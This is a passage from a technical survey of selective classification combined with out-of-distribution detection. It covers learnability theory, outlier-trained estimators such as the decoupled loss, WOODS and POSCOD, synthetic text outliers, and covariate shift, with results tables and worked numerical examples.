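| MSP | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| MSP and ODIN | 17.40 | 13.51 | 9.27 | 12.21 | 11.02 |
| ODIN | 19.79 | 16.78 | 10.08 | 11.16 | 11.54 |
| MSP and ASH | 18.74 | 13.47 | 6.82 | 6.95 | 8.66 |
| ASH | 19.04 | 13.76 | 6.95 | 7.03 | 8.85 |

The sum of MSP and ODIN performs almost exactly like MSP, and the sum of MSP and ASH almost exactly like ASH. MSP lies between 0 and 1, so adding an OOD score that varies by only thousandths hardly changes the ranking, while a score that varies by tens almost entirely determines it. The formula for the weight is correct for the true density ratio, but it can't correct for a score in different units. On SSB-hard, the sum with ASH is worse than MSP alone.

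SIRC can benefit even from a weak score. GradNorm alone is worse than MSP on all five sets, with an AuSRT of 23.95 on SSB-hard and 12.95 on iNaturalist, but using SIRC to combine the two improves on MSP alone on all five. The form that is optimal in theory is therefore not always the better choice when only ordinary OOD scores are available.

### Why no method works for every kind of outlier

No method can learn the right rule for every distribution from ID data alone, although better scores would help. Researchers study whether such a rule can be learned using the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as we like to the best possible result, with a probability as high as we like. The number of examples needed may depend on the required accuracy and probability, but not on the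 distributions.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) apply this definition to OOD detection and extend results from an earlier conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). The algorithm receives labelled ID examples and must then classify ID inputs and recognise outliers. The researchers prove that no algorithm can do this if every combination of ID and outlier distributions is allowed, except in the trivial case where all the candidate classifiers agree on which inputs to call outliers.

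Their argument starts from the condition that a problem is learnable only if, for every share of outliers, the lowest risk on the mixture equals the weighted average of the lowest risks on ID inputs and on outliers separately. This holds only if a single classifier can be nearly best on both. Suppose some photographs of the sky are ID and others are outliers, and nothing in the image distinguishes them. If outliers never occur, the best classifier labels the sky pictures, and if almost every input is an outlier, it rejects them. The training sample is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can reliably return the right classifier in both.

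This argument relies on the unknown share of outliers. Franc and colleagues remove that share from the problem by fixing a minimum TPR, but they prove that SCOD is still not PAC learnable from ID data alone. Their definition of PAC learnability requires the algorithm to come within ε₁ of the lowest SCOD risk and miss the minimum TPR by at most ε₂. No algorithm that chooses from at least two different rejectors can guarantee this for every distribution.

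An example shows why. Suppose 10% of ID photographs show sky, 10% show snow and 80% show neither, and the classifier makes no errors on any of them. The minimum TPR is 90%, and α is 0.5. Consider two possible outlier distributions:

| Outliers | Best rejector | TPR | FPR | SCOD risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All look like the sky pictures | rejects sky, accepts the rest | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| All look like the snow pictures | rejects snow, accepts the rest | 90% | 0% | 0 |

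The rejector may reject at most 10% of ID inputs. This is enough to reject all the sky pictures, all the snow pictures, or half of each, so the shares of sky and snow pictures that it accepts must add up to at least 100%. These shares are the FPRs for the two outlier distributions. At least one FPR is therefore 50% or more, which gives a SCOD risk of at least 0.25 where zero was possible.

The training examples come from P_in, which is the same in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between sky and snow. Even knowing P_in exactly would not help. If the algorithm chooses at random, it fails with probability at least one half in one of the two cases. The true γ in the regret bound for a sky picture is 0.09 if the outliers show sky and 1 if they show snow, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.45 in one of the cases.

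Franc and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for an efficient SCOD algorithm that uses only ID data and makes no assumption about the distributions. Their conclusion concerns guarantees for every distribution, so a particular score can still work well on particular outliers, as the Residual did on SVHN. But that success does not guarantee good results on other outliers, and the Residual did worse than MSP on ImageNet-O.

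### Assumptions that make learning possible

In the sky and snow example, outliers look exactly like some ID inputs. Fang and colleagues show that OOD detection can be unlearnable even when the two never overlap. One of their theorems concerns sets of candidate classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary supervised learning works. OOD detection is still unlearnable if, for every input, at least one candidate calls it an outlier, and some candidate accepts infinitely many inputs. A finite training sample leaves most of those accepted inputs unseen, and each unseen input could be ID or an outlier.

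OOD detection can be learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the two distributions do not overlap. An algorithm could accept only the inputs it saw in training, and with enough examples it would have seen nearly all the ID inputs likely to occur. For this case with a single ID class, Fang and colleagues prove that the candidate rules must include almost every possible way of dividing the inputs. The number of possible digital photographs of a given size is finite, but too large for this to help in practice. There are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour.

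A more useful assumption limits which outliers can accompany which ID data. Fang and colleagues consider a finite number of possible ID distributions, since researchers build their systems from a finite number of datasets. OOD detection is then learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds, meaning that for each ID distribution, one classifier is nearly best both on the ID inputs and on every outlier distribution that may occur with them. The algorithm then only has to identify the ID distribution, which it can do from the training data. Sky and snow outliers violate the condition if both are possible. Fang and colleagues argue that learning is possible for images when outliers differ clearly from ID images in both content and style. House numbers among photographs of animals fit this description better than foxes among dogs do.

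Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, instead relax the definition of learning. The results discussed so far concern uniform learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under this requirement, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases.

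Non-uniform learning can help when, for example, there is a gap between ID inputs and outliers. A detector could accept every input within some distance of a training example and shrink that distance slowly as the sample grows. It would eventually separate the two, but a narrow gap would take more examples than a wide one, so no single sample size is enough for all gaps. Non-uniform learning does not help in the sky and snow example, because the algorithm fails on one of the distributions at every sample size.

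An engineer can also assume a form for P_out. If outliers are spread evenly over a known range, the density ratio is a constant divided by P_in(x), which the engineer can estimate from ID data. The one-dimensional example from the section on single scores has this form, and its optimal rule accepts x = 1 and rejects x = 3. But suppose the outliers have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the same constants, the weighted sum is then 0.38 at x = 1 and 0.05 at x = 3, so the system should instead reject x = 1 and accept x = 3. The ID data would be identical in both cases, so the engineer could not detect the mistake from it.

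## Learning the rule from data that contain outliers

An engineer who has examples of outliers can train a network to distinguish them from ID inputs, and so estimate the density ratio g(x) on the correct scale without assuming a form for P_out. Some methods need outliers with no ID inputs among them, while others can use an unlabelled mixture from deployment.

### Training with clean outliers

Outlier Exposure adds a second term to the usual training loss to train the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the labels when it receives an outlier. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) keeps the training outliers separate from the test outliers, because engineers may not know in advance which outliers a system will receive. It reports that the training generalizes to outliers from other sources.

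Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived what this and several related methods would learn with unlimited data. Let ρ be the number of outliers per ID example in training, or the equivalent weight in the loss. The probability that an input is ID is then

q(x) = 1 / (1 + ρ · g(x))

With Outlier Exposure, the probability of label y approaches

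p_y = q(x) · P_in(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / L

where L is the number of labels. The MSP of such a network is therefore q(x) · (1 − e(x)) + (1 − q(x)) / L, which depends on both quantities in the optimal rule.

Other methods combine the same two quantities differently. One adds a "background" class for outliers, and another fine-tunes the network so that its energy separates ID examples from outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues define energy with a minus sign, so this training makes it low on ID examples and high on outliers. The table uses the opposite sign, as in the section on scores.

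| Training method | Score | What the score becomes with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier, ID against outliers | its output | q(x) |
| Energy fine-tuned on outliers | energy | q(x) times a positive constant, plus another constant |
| Background class | one minus the probability of that class | q(x) |
| Background class | largest probability among the known classes | q(x) · (1 − e(x)) |
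| Outlier Exposure | MSP | q(x) · (1 − e(x)) + (1 − q(x)) / L |

Bitterwolf and colleagues study OOD detection alone, where the first three scores are optimal if the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers. These scores don't include the conditional error, which SCOD also requires. The fourth score, the product from the section on combining scores, is optimal under a total budget if accepting an outlier is as bad as accepting a misclassified input and the training outliers match those in deployment in kind and number.

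The last score is optimal under the same conditions for a user with slightly different priorities, who assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label on an ID input and a loss of 1 − 1/L to accepting an outlier. The score equals one minus the expected loss of answering. The two mistakes count almost equally when there are 100 labels, but when the only labels are cat and dog, accepting an outlier counts half as much as a wrong label, because the training treats an outlier like an animal that is equally likely to be either. Real networks can fall well short of this ideal, as the mixed results for Outlier Exposure on misclassified inputs showed.

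Bitterwolf and colleagues found that all these methods detected OOD inputs about equally well in experiments with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the methods were trained identically. They also proved that ranking inputs by P_in(x) alone gives the same order as an ideal binary classifier trained to separate ID inputs from uniform noise, which helps explain why density estimates have been weak OOD scores.

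### Separate losses or an extra class

Narasimhan and colleagues adapt one of these methods to the joint task. Their decoupled loss trains a network with the usual logits and one additional output s(x):

average over ID examples of (−log p_y + log(1 + exp(−s(x)))) + average over outliers of log(1 + exp(s(x)))

The first term trains the classifier to predict labels, and the other two train s(x) to separate ID examples from outliers. With unlimited data, s(x) approaches the logarithm of P_in(x) / P_out(x), so exp(−s(x)) estimates g(x). If s(x) is 1.1, the estimate is about 0.33.

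Clean outliers also make it possible to reduce the second part of the previous section's error bound, the average error in γ(x) = P_in(x) / (P_in(x) + P_out(x)). Narasimhan and colleagues show that this error is at most the square root of half the excess binary loss, which is the average loss over an equal mixture of P_in and P_out minus its lowest possible value. If the excess is 0.02, the average error in γ is at most 0.1. This guarantee requires the training outliers to come from the same P_out as those in deployment.

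Their coupled loss instead adds "reject" to the list of labels. An ID example with label y contributes

−log p_y − (1 − C_in) · log p_reject

and an outlier contributes −C_out · log p_reject, again averaged within each group. C_in and C_out are the constants c_in and c_out of the optimal rule, each divided by 1 − c_in − c_out. (The paper prints the loss without this division, which gives the optimal rule only if accepted misclassifications have a weight of 1.) Without outliers, this is Mozannar and Sontag's loss from the section on scores.

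With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, C_in is 0.4 and C_out is 0.6. An ideally trained network then gives "reject" the highest probability when the largest value of P_in(y | x) is below 0.6 + 0.6 · g(x), which matches the optimal rule. But the constants are part of this training loss, so changing them requires retraining the network. With the decoupled loss, an engineer can change them without retraining. Narasimhan and colleagues use the decoupled loss in their experiments.

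### Unlabelled data from deployment

Clean outliers are hard to obtain. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, point out that outliers collected offline may not resemble those in deployment, and that removing ID inputs from such a collection takes a lot of work. They propose using the inputs that a deployed classifier receives anyway. These "wild" data cost almost nothing and need no labels, but they contain ID inputs too:

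P_mix = π_mix · P_in + (1 − π_mix) · P_out

Here π_mix is the share of ID inputs in the mixture, which may differ from the share π in the later test stream.

WOODS minimises the share of the mixture that the detector accepts, while keeping the share of labelled ID inputs it rejects and the classifier's error within set limits. The limit on rejected ID inputs makes the mixture a usable substitute for clean outliers. Suppose half the mixture is ID and the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It then accepts 47.5% of the mixture plus half of the FPR. The 47.5% is fixed, so the detector can lower the total only by accepting fewer outliers.

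To train a neural network this way, Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace the counts of accepted and misclassified inputs with smooth losses. They increase the penalty on a constraint whenever the network violates it by more than a small tolerance. They prove that the result approaches the best possible detector as the number of samples grows, under conditions that limit the network's flexibility. The bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the share of outliers, so it is fifty times larger for a mixture with 1% outliers than for one with 50%. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the average FPR95 of their method, WOODS, was 48.1 points lower than that of a strong baseline trained on ID data alone, and 7.4 points lower than that of Outlier Exposure.

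WOODS does not solve the joint task, because its detector isn't rewarded for rejecting ambiguous ID inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues add that the mixture can't simply replace clean outliers when the limit applies to all rejections. If the test stream has the same composition as the mixture, that limit already determines the share of the mixture that the system accepts, so trying to minimise that share would achieve nothing.

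Later work makes fewer assumptions about the mixture. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) allows the test outliers to belong to different classes than the outliers in the mixture. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) adds a third component to the mixture, inputs from known classes whose appearance has changed.

Researchers usually assemble their "wild" data from existing collections, so they know where the outliers come from and roughly how many there are, which an organisation with real logs usually doesn't know. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests WOODS on a classifier for plant diseases, combines held-out plant images with images from ImageNet-O and assumes about half of each. It uses a method trained on labelled outliers as an approximate upper bound.

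### From a mixture to the density ratio

Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues use the mixture to estimate g(x) and put the result into the optimal rule. If an engineer trained the decoupled loss with the mixture in place of clean outliers, exp(−s(x)) would estimate

P_mix(x) / P_in(x) = π_mix + (1 − π_mix) · g(x)

To recover g(x), the engineer has to know π_mix. The loss-based estimator of Narasimhan and colleagues finds it with a small sample of "strict inliers", which are inputs that could not be outliers, such as pictures that clearly show a cat or a dog. The procedure is:

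1. Train the logits and s(x) with the decoupled loss, using labelled ID examples and the mixture.
2. Apply the softmax to the logits and estimate e(x) as one minus the MSP.
3. Average exp(−s(x)) over the strict inliers. Their density ratio is zero, so this average estimates π_mix.
4. Subtract this estimate from exp(−s(x)) and divide by one minus the estimate, which gives g(x).
5. Put e(x) and g(x) into the optimal rule and tune λ to the rejection budget.

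The estimate of π_mix can also serve as an estimate of π in the last step, if the mixture has the same composition as the test stream.

Franc and colleagues call their method POSCOD. They start with m labelled ID inputs and n unlabelled ones, and need no strict inliers:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled inputs and estimate e(x) from its softmax output.
2. Combine the two sets and mark each input as "labelled" or "unlabelled".
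3. Train a second model on the classifier's features to predict this mark. The model includes a constant a, from which the engineer calculates π_mix as a · m / n.
4. Convert the predicted probabilities into g(x).
5. Combine e(x) and g(x) in the weighted sum for a minimum TPR, and choose the threshold at which the required share of labelled ID inputs passes.

The conversion in step 4 is

g(x) = (P(unlabelled | x) / P(labelled | x)) · m / (n · (1 − π_mix)) − π_mix / (1 − π_mix)

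(Franc and colleagues write it with the share of outliers, 1 − π_mix, and the share of unlabelled inputs, n / (m + n).) Suppose both sets have the same size, half the mixture is ID, and an input is two thirds as common in the mixture as in the ID data. The two methods get the same ratio:

| | Loss-based estimator | POSCOD |
|---|---|---|
| Output for this input | exp(−s(x)) = 0.667 | P(labelled) = 0.6, P(unlabelled) = 0.4 |
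| P_mix / P_in | 0.667 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667 |
| g(x) with π_mix = 0.5 | (0.667 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.333 | 0.667 · 2 − 1 = 0.333 |
| g(x) with π_mix misjudged as 0.4 | (0.667 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.444 | 0.667 · 1.667 − 0.667 = 0.444 |

The error in the last row can change a decision. If the input has a conditional error of 0.18, the rule with c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3 compares 0.5 · 0.18 + 0.3 · g(x) with 0.2. The sum is 0.19 with the correct ratio, so the system accepts the input, but 0.22 with the wrong one, so the system rejects it.

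POSCOD is less sensitive to misjudging π_mix, which multiplies every ratio by one constant and shifts it by another. With a minimum TPR, the shift changes all scores equally, so the ranking stays the same and the threshold shifts by the same amount. Franc and colleagues therefore omit the second term of the conversion. The multiplication still matters because it changes the weight of g(x) relative to e(x). Under a total budget, λ sets both the weight on g(x) and the threshold, so tuning it cannot cancel the shift.

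### When the share of ID inputs is hard to estimate

In their experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues use a random sample of ID inputs in place of strict inliers. This works only if few outliers resemble ID inputs. The average of P_mix / P_in over random ID inputs is the share of the mixture that falls where ID inputs can occur, which is larger than π_mix if outliers fall there too.

The three kinds of picture from the section on the optimal rule show how large the difference can be. Suppose half the mixture is ID:

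| Pictures | Share of ID inputs | g(x) | P_mix / P_in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp animals | 70% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Blurred animals | 25% | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Full of sky | 5% | 16 | 8.50 |

The average over random ID pictures is exactly 1, because every outlier falls into a category that also contains ID pictures. The estimated share of outliers in the mixture would then be zero, and the estimator would divide by zero. Using only sharp animal pictures would give 0.54, close to the correct value. For CIFAR-100 photographs and house numbers, which overlap much less, a random sample may be good enough.

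Even the sharp animals do not give exactly 0.5, and no other method could do better from these data. About 7% of the outliers could be distributed over the three kinds of picture exactly as ID inputs are, so the data would look the same as a mixture of 54% ID inputs and the remaining outliers. Franc and colleagues therefore assume that P_out cannot be split into a part distributed like P_in and something else. They think this assumption usually holds in practice.

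### The corrected sigmoid

Both methods train a model to tell labelled ID inputs from the mixture. The usual choice is a sigmoid, which converts s(x) into a probability:

P(labelled | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x)))

The estimated probability that an input came from the labelled data rather than the mixture can take any value between 0 and 1, but the true probability is at most 1 / 1.5, or 0.667, when the two samples are the same size and half the mixture is ID. This is because any ID input is then at least half as common in the mixture as in the labelled data.

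Suppose the model nevertheless outputs 0.77 for an ambiguous animal. Then exp(−s(x)) is 0.3, and the estimated ratio is (0.3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.4, although a ratio can't be negative. If the animal's conditional error is 0.5, the system should reject it even with a ratio of zero, because 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 is above 0.2. The negative ratio lowers the sum to 0.13, so the system accepts it. Replacing negative ratios with zero would fix this case, but the model would still have the wrong shape elsewhere.

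Franc and colleagues add the constant a to the denominator:

P(labelled | x) = 1 / (1 + a + exp(θ · φ(x)))

Here φ(x) is the feature vector with an added 1, θ contains the learned weights, and a is never negative (the paper writes |a|). The probability now stays below 1 / (1 + a), and fitting the model determines a and θ together. In the worked case, a is 0.5 and the exponential is 0.167. Dividing the exponential by the share of outliers, 0.5, gives 0.333 again. An exponential is always positive, so the estimated ratio is positive whenever the estimated share of outliers is.

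The corrected sigmoid is exact if the features of ID inputs and outliers are normally distributed with the same covariance, because the logarithm of g(x) is then linear in the features. Franc and colleagues do not require this assumption, but they say engineers should check how well the model fits their own data. The correction is probably most useful for a simple model of this kind, because a linear function of the features cannot in general keep s(x) within the correct limit, as a deep network can learn to do.

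### Results for the loss-based estimator

Narasimhan and colleagues tested their estimator on CIFAR-100 with equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers in the test set and c_fn = 0.75. In one experiment, the outliers in the training mixture came from the same collection as the test outliers. In two others, they came from the broad image collections 300K Random Images and OpenImages, respectively. The table compares the estimator's AUC-RC (lower is better) with that of MSP and the plug-in estimator based on the Residual, which uses only ID data.

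| Test outliers | MSP | Plug-in, Residual | Loss-based, matching outliers | Loss-based, 300K Random Images | Loss-based, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.307 | 0.205 | 0.221 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Places | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.199 | 0.305 | 0.182 |
| LSUN | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.209 | 0.243 | 0.267 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.388 | 0.321 | 0.215 | 0.187 | 0.186 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.264 | 0.218 | 0.249 | 0.292 |

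With matching outliers, the loss-based estimator had the lowest AUC-RC of all the methods on four of these five sets, even though the mixtures contained only 10% outliers. But on SVHN, the estimator trained without outliers did better.

When the training outliers differed from the test outliers, the results depended on which two datasets were used. Training with OpenImages outliers helped a great deal on Places but not on SVHN, where the loss-based estimator did slightly worse than MSP. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute such failures to poor estimates of the density ratio. A network that has learned to separate CIFAR-100 from general photographs will not necessarily give images of house numbers a high ratio.

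Training on OpenImages also gave a better result on Places than training on outliers from Places did, but the mismatched mixtures contained 90% outliers instead of 10%. Because the experiments changed both the kind and the proportion of outliers, the table can't show how much harm the mismatch did by itself.

With matching outliers, most of the improvement over MSP came from training on outliers rather than from the optimal rule. One baseline also uses the decoupled loss but compares the output for outliers with the largest logit instead of applying the optimal rule. Its AUC-RC was 0.072 to 0.158 lower than that of MSP, and the optimal rule lowered it by a further 0.014 to 0.021.

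The rule made a larger difference when outliers were rare. With 300K Random Images in training and only 1% outliers in an SVHN test, the same baseline had an AUC-RC of 0.115 (lower is better), compared with 0.084 for Outlier Exposure, 0.065 for the loss-based estimator and 0.063 for MSP. Training on outliers had made the baseline and Outlier Exposure worse where ID errors dominate, while the loss-based estimator nearly matched MSP.

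### Results for POSCOD

Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD on ImageNet with mixtures that were half outliers. They compared the corrected sigmoid with a standard one. For each, they combined the estimated ratio with MSP in two ways, using settings that need no tuning on test data. The table gives the AuSRT in percent, with equal weight on the two parts of the risk.

| Sigmoid | Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
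|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Weighted sum (POSCOD) | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |
| Corrected | SIRC | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Standard | Weighted sum | 7.28 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 5.33 | 7.22 |
| Standard | SIRC | 11.27 | 9.28 | 4.34 | 5.94 | 7.22 |
| None | MSP alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |

POSCOD had the lowest AuSRT on all five sets. On four of them, it did slightly better than the weighted sum from the section on combining scores, which was trained on clean outliers, so the ID inputs in the mixture did little harm.

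Replacing the standard sigmoid with the corrected one lowered the AuSRT of the weighted sum by 0.7 to 1.4 points. SIRC got worse on every set with the corrected sigmoid, which suggests that its default settings are poorly suited to those ratios. With the standard sigmoid, SIRC beat the weighted sum on iNaturalist (4.34 against 5.15) and matched it on OpenImage-O.

These results come from favourable conditions, because Franc and colleagues trained on up to half of each outlier set and tested on the rest, so the training and test outliers always came from the same collection. The mismatched experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that POSCOD could lose much of its lead if the outliers changed after the engineer had collected the mixture. Under a minimum TPR, a change only in the number of outliers would not matter.

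The two groups used different data and measures, so their results do not show which estimator is better. Franc and colleagues say that earlier work with a standard sigmoid does not estimate the share of outliers. The sigmoid itself does not, but the loss-based estimator estimates the share in a separate step.

### Outliers generated by a model

A system that is not yet in use has no deployment data, so some researchers generate outliers instead. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, describe an earlier method that erases the known object from a photograph and fills the gap with something else. They apply the idea to text, using the language model Llama 3 70B to write the outliers.

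To generate outliers close to the ID data, the researchers include ID texts in the prompt as examples. For distant outliers, they first ask the model for a few sample texts and then use those as examples to generate the rest. After removing repetitive and low-quality texts, they fine-tune a smaller model, Llama-2 13B, to sort texts into three classes. In one task, the classes are toxic comments, harmless comments and outliers. In the other, the classes are harmful responses from a language model, acceptable responses and outliers.

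The table gives the FPR95 for a classifier trained on synthetic outliers, for one trained on real outliers, and for the best of four scores (MSP, energy, ReAct and DICE) on a classifier trained without outliers. The last column gives the accuracy on ID texts of the classifier trained on synthetic outliers. The classifier trained without outliers was 92.0% accurate on comments and 83.5% accurate on responses.

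| ID data | Test outliers | Best of four scores | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| Comments | Programming problems | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.5% |
| Comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| Comments | Other toxic texts (ToxiGen) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 89.3% |
| Responses | Maths problems | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 82.0% |
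| Responses | Programming problems | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.6% |
| Responses | Other kinds of harm, first set | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% | 68.9% |
| Responses | Other kinds of harm, second set | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% | 79.8% |

Synthetic outliers worked as well as real ones when the test outliers came from a different domain. They were clearly worse when the outliers resembled the ID texts, though still much better than the four scores. With the extra class, ID accuracy was below the baseline on six of the eight pairs in Abbas and colleagues' own results, by almost 15 points in the worst case, although they say it matched or exceeded the baseline for nearly all pairs.

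Keeping the two tasks separate avoids this loss. In another experiment, Abbas and colleagues left the original classifier unchanged and trained a second model solely to detect outliers. With film reviews as outliers, the two models together had an FPR95 of 8.1%, against 10.2% for the three-class model, and kept the original classifier's accuracy of 92.0%.

The low error rates depend partly on knowing which kinds of outliers to generate. The researchers wrote prompts for each kind of outlier in the test, so the detector was trained on imitations of the texts used to test it. Another detector, trained on synthetic toxic texts and maths problems, rejected programming problems with an FPR95 of zero. This is evidence of some generalisation, but maths and programming problems are both very different from online comments.

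Abbas and colleagues also tested selective classification, using a three-class Llama-2 7B model to rank the texts and a separate two-class model to label them. With comments as ID data and ToxiGen as outliers, rejecting 20% of the inputs removed 60% of the outliers, compared with 34% for DICE. They ranked the texts only by the probability of the outlier class, so uncertainty between "toxic" and "harmless" did not affect which texts were rejected.

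The three-class model contains enough information to apply the optimal rule instead. Its three classes had similar numbers of training examples, so there were about two ID texts for each outlier. With ideal training, g(x) would be twice the probability of the outlier class divided by the combined probability of the other two. For example, an outlier probability of 0.2 would give a ratio of 2 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.5. The probabilities of "toxic" and "harmless", rescaled to sum to one, would give e(x). But this ratio is for the synthetic outliers, and it is correct for real ones only if the language model has reproduced their distribution as well as their general appearance.

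## Shifted inputs that still have a correct label

A classifier trained on sharp photographs of cats and dogs has no correct label for a fox, but it does have one for a noisy photograph or pencil sketch of a dog. The fox is an example of label shift, also called semantic shift. The noisy photograph and the sketch are examples of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different from the training data but still belong to one of the classifier's classes. Both kinds of input are OOD because they come from a distribution other than P_in. The previous sections assumed that every label is wrong for an outlier, which is not true under covariate shift.

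The second term of the SCOD objective, c_fn · P_out(r(x) = 0), penalizes every accepted OOD input, even one the classifier labels correctly. Suppose noisy photographs count as OOD and are as common as clean ones. With c_fn = 0.75, correctly labelling a noisy photograph of a dog "dog" then incurs three times the penalty of labelling a clean one "cat". Before using the objective, a designer has to decide whether the system should reject inputs because of where they come from or because the classifier is likely to mislabel them.

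### Origin or likely error

A system that rejects by likely error needs the probability that its label is wrong, whatever the source of the input:

P(label is wrong | x) = q(x) · e(x) + (1 − q(x)) · e_out(x)

Here q(x) is the probability that x is ID, e(x) is the conditional error, and e_out(x) is the probability that the label is wrong if x is OOD. For new classes, e_out(x) is always 1. Take an input with q(x) = 0.2 and e(x) = 0.05. If the outliers are foxes, a new class, the label has an 81% chance of being wrong. If they are noisy dogs that the classifier mislabels 10% of the time, the chance is 9%. The classifier should therefore reject the input in the first case but perhaps not in the second, even though the density ratio is the same.

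Sometimes a shift changes only how common each input is, not the label probabilities for a given input. Then e_out(x) equals e(x), so the optimal rule no longer depends on the density ratio and is Chow's rule again. However, the softmax output estimates e(x) well only for inputs like the training examples, so an OOD score may still help detect when the estimate is unreliable.

The main argument for rejecting by origin is that nobody can measure e_out(x) without labelled examples of the shifted inputs. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) notes that standard confidence scores are often miscalibrated under shift. It adds that conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, does not automatically keep its guarantees on shifted data. A clinic that has tested its classifier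 on scans from one machine may therefore want it to reject scans from another until someone has checked its accuracy on them. The operator may also need to know about the shift itself, for instance if a dirty lens caused it.

The argument for rejecting by likely error is that the user wants correct labels, and rejecting every shifted input discards some of them. If the clinic replaces its scanner, every new scan is shifted, and a perfect detector of shifted inputs would reject them all, including those the classifier would label correctly. Jaeger and colleagues object to testing whether a method detects inputs labeled "outlier" instead of whether it detects the classifier's failures, and their objection applies here too.

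Engineers can avoid the choice for changes they foresee by adding labelled examples to the training data. If they add noisy photographs, for instance, such photographs become ID, and the system learns to estimate how often it mislabels them.

### Corrupted photographs as outliers

Narasimhan and colleagues ran one test in which the outliers had correct labels. The ID inputs were CIFAR-100 images, and the outliers were the same kind of images altered by 15 types of corruption. Half the test inputs were corrupted, and c_fn was 0.75. Methods that train on outliers received 90% images from 300K Random Images and 10% ID images.

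| Method | Trained with outliers | AUC-RC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 0.359 |
| SIRC, Residual | no | 0.355 |
| Plug-in, Residual | no | 0.343 |
| Decoupled loss without the optimal rule | yes | 0.214 |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 0.204 |
| Loss-based estimator | yes | 0.185 |

The methods trained on ID data alone score close to 0.375, the value for a random order, so they barely separate corrupted images from clean ones. The loss-based estimator separates them well, although its training outliers came from a different collection of images. The optimal rule also helps, lowering the AUC-RC by 0.029 compared with the same loss without it.

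The test does not show that the loss-based estimator gives fewer wrong labels, because AUC-RC counts every accepted corrupted image as a mistake, even if its label is correct. The paper does not report the classifier's accuracy on these images. To see how much this counting rule matters, suppose the classifier labels 70% of the clean images and 50% of the corrupted ones correctly. One perfect ranking accepts all clean images before any corrupted ones, and another accepts all correctly labelled images before any mislabelled ones. Both accept images in random order within each group.

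| Ranking | AUC-RC (every accepted corrupted image counts) | AURC (only wrong labels count) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean before corrupted | 0.179 | 0.331 |
| Correct before mislabelled | 0.336 | 0.094 |

A rejector that made no avoidable errors would score 0.336, not much better than MSP did in the actual test. The result therefore supports using the loss-based estimator to reject inputs by origin, but does not show whether it is better than MSP for rejecting inputs by likely error.

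### Generalised selective classification

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, reject inputs according to how likely the classifier is to be wrong. Their framework, generalised selective classification, covers ID inputs, inputs from new classes and covariate-shifted inputs. It aims for low selective risk at each level of coverage, measured on a test stream that contains all three kinds. An accepted fox always counts as an error, while an accepted noisy dog counts only if its label is wrong. The framework has no c_fn, so a user who considers foxes more harmful than mislabelled dogs cannot give them more weight. Without that weight, the optimal rule is Chow's rule applied to the probability of error in the whole test stream.

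Liang and colleagues want a post-hoc score that does not need the training data, which may be private or, for large pretrained models, hard to obtain. They start from the fact that rescaling the logits can change the ranking by MSP but not the ranking by logit margin. Suppose a classifier with three labels produces these logits for two photographs:

| Photograph | Logits | Margin | MSP | MSP after multiplying all logits by 4 |
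|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, −8 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 2, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.624 | 0.984 |

Multiplying the logits changes none of the predicted labels, but it reverses the order in which MSP ranks the photographs. Liang and colleagues prove that as the multiplier grows, the rankings given by MSP, entropy and DOCTOR all approach the ranking given by the margin.

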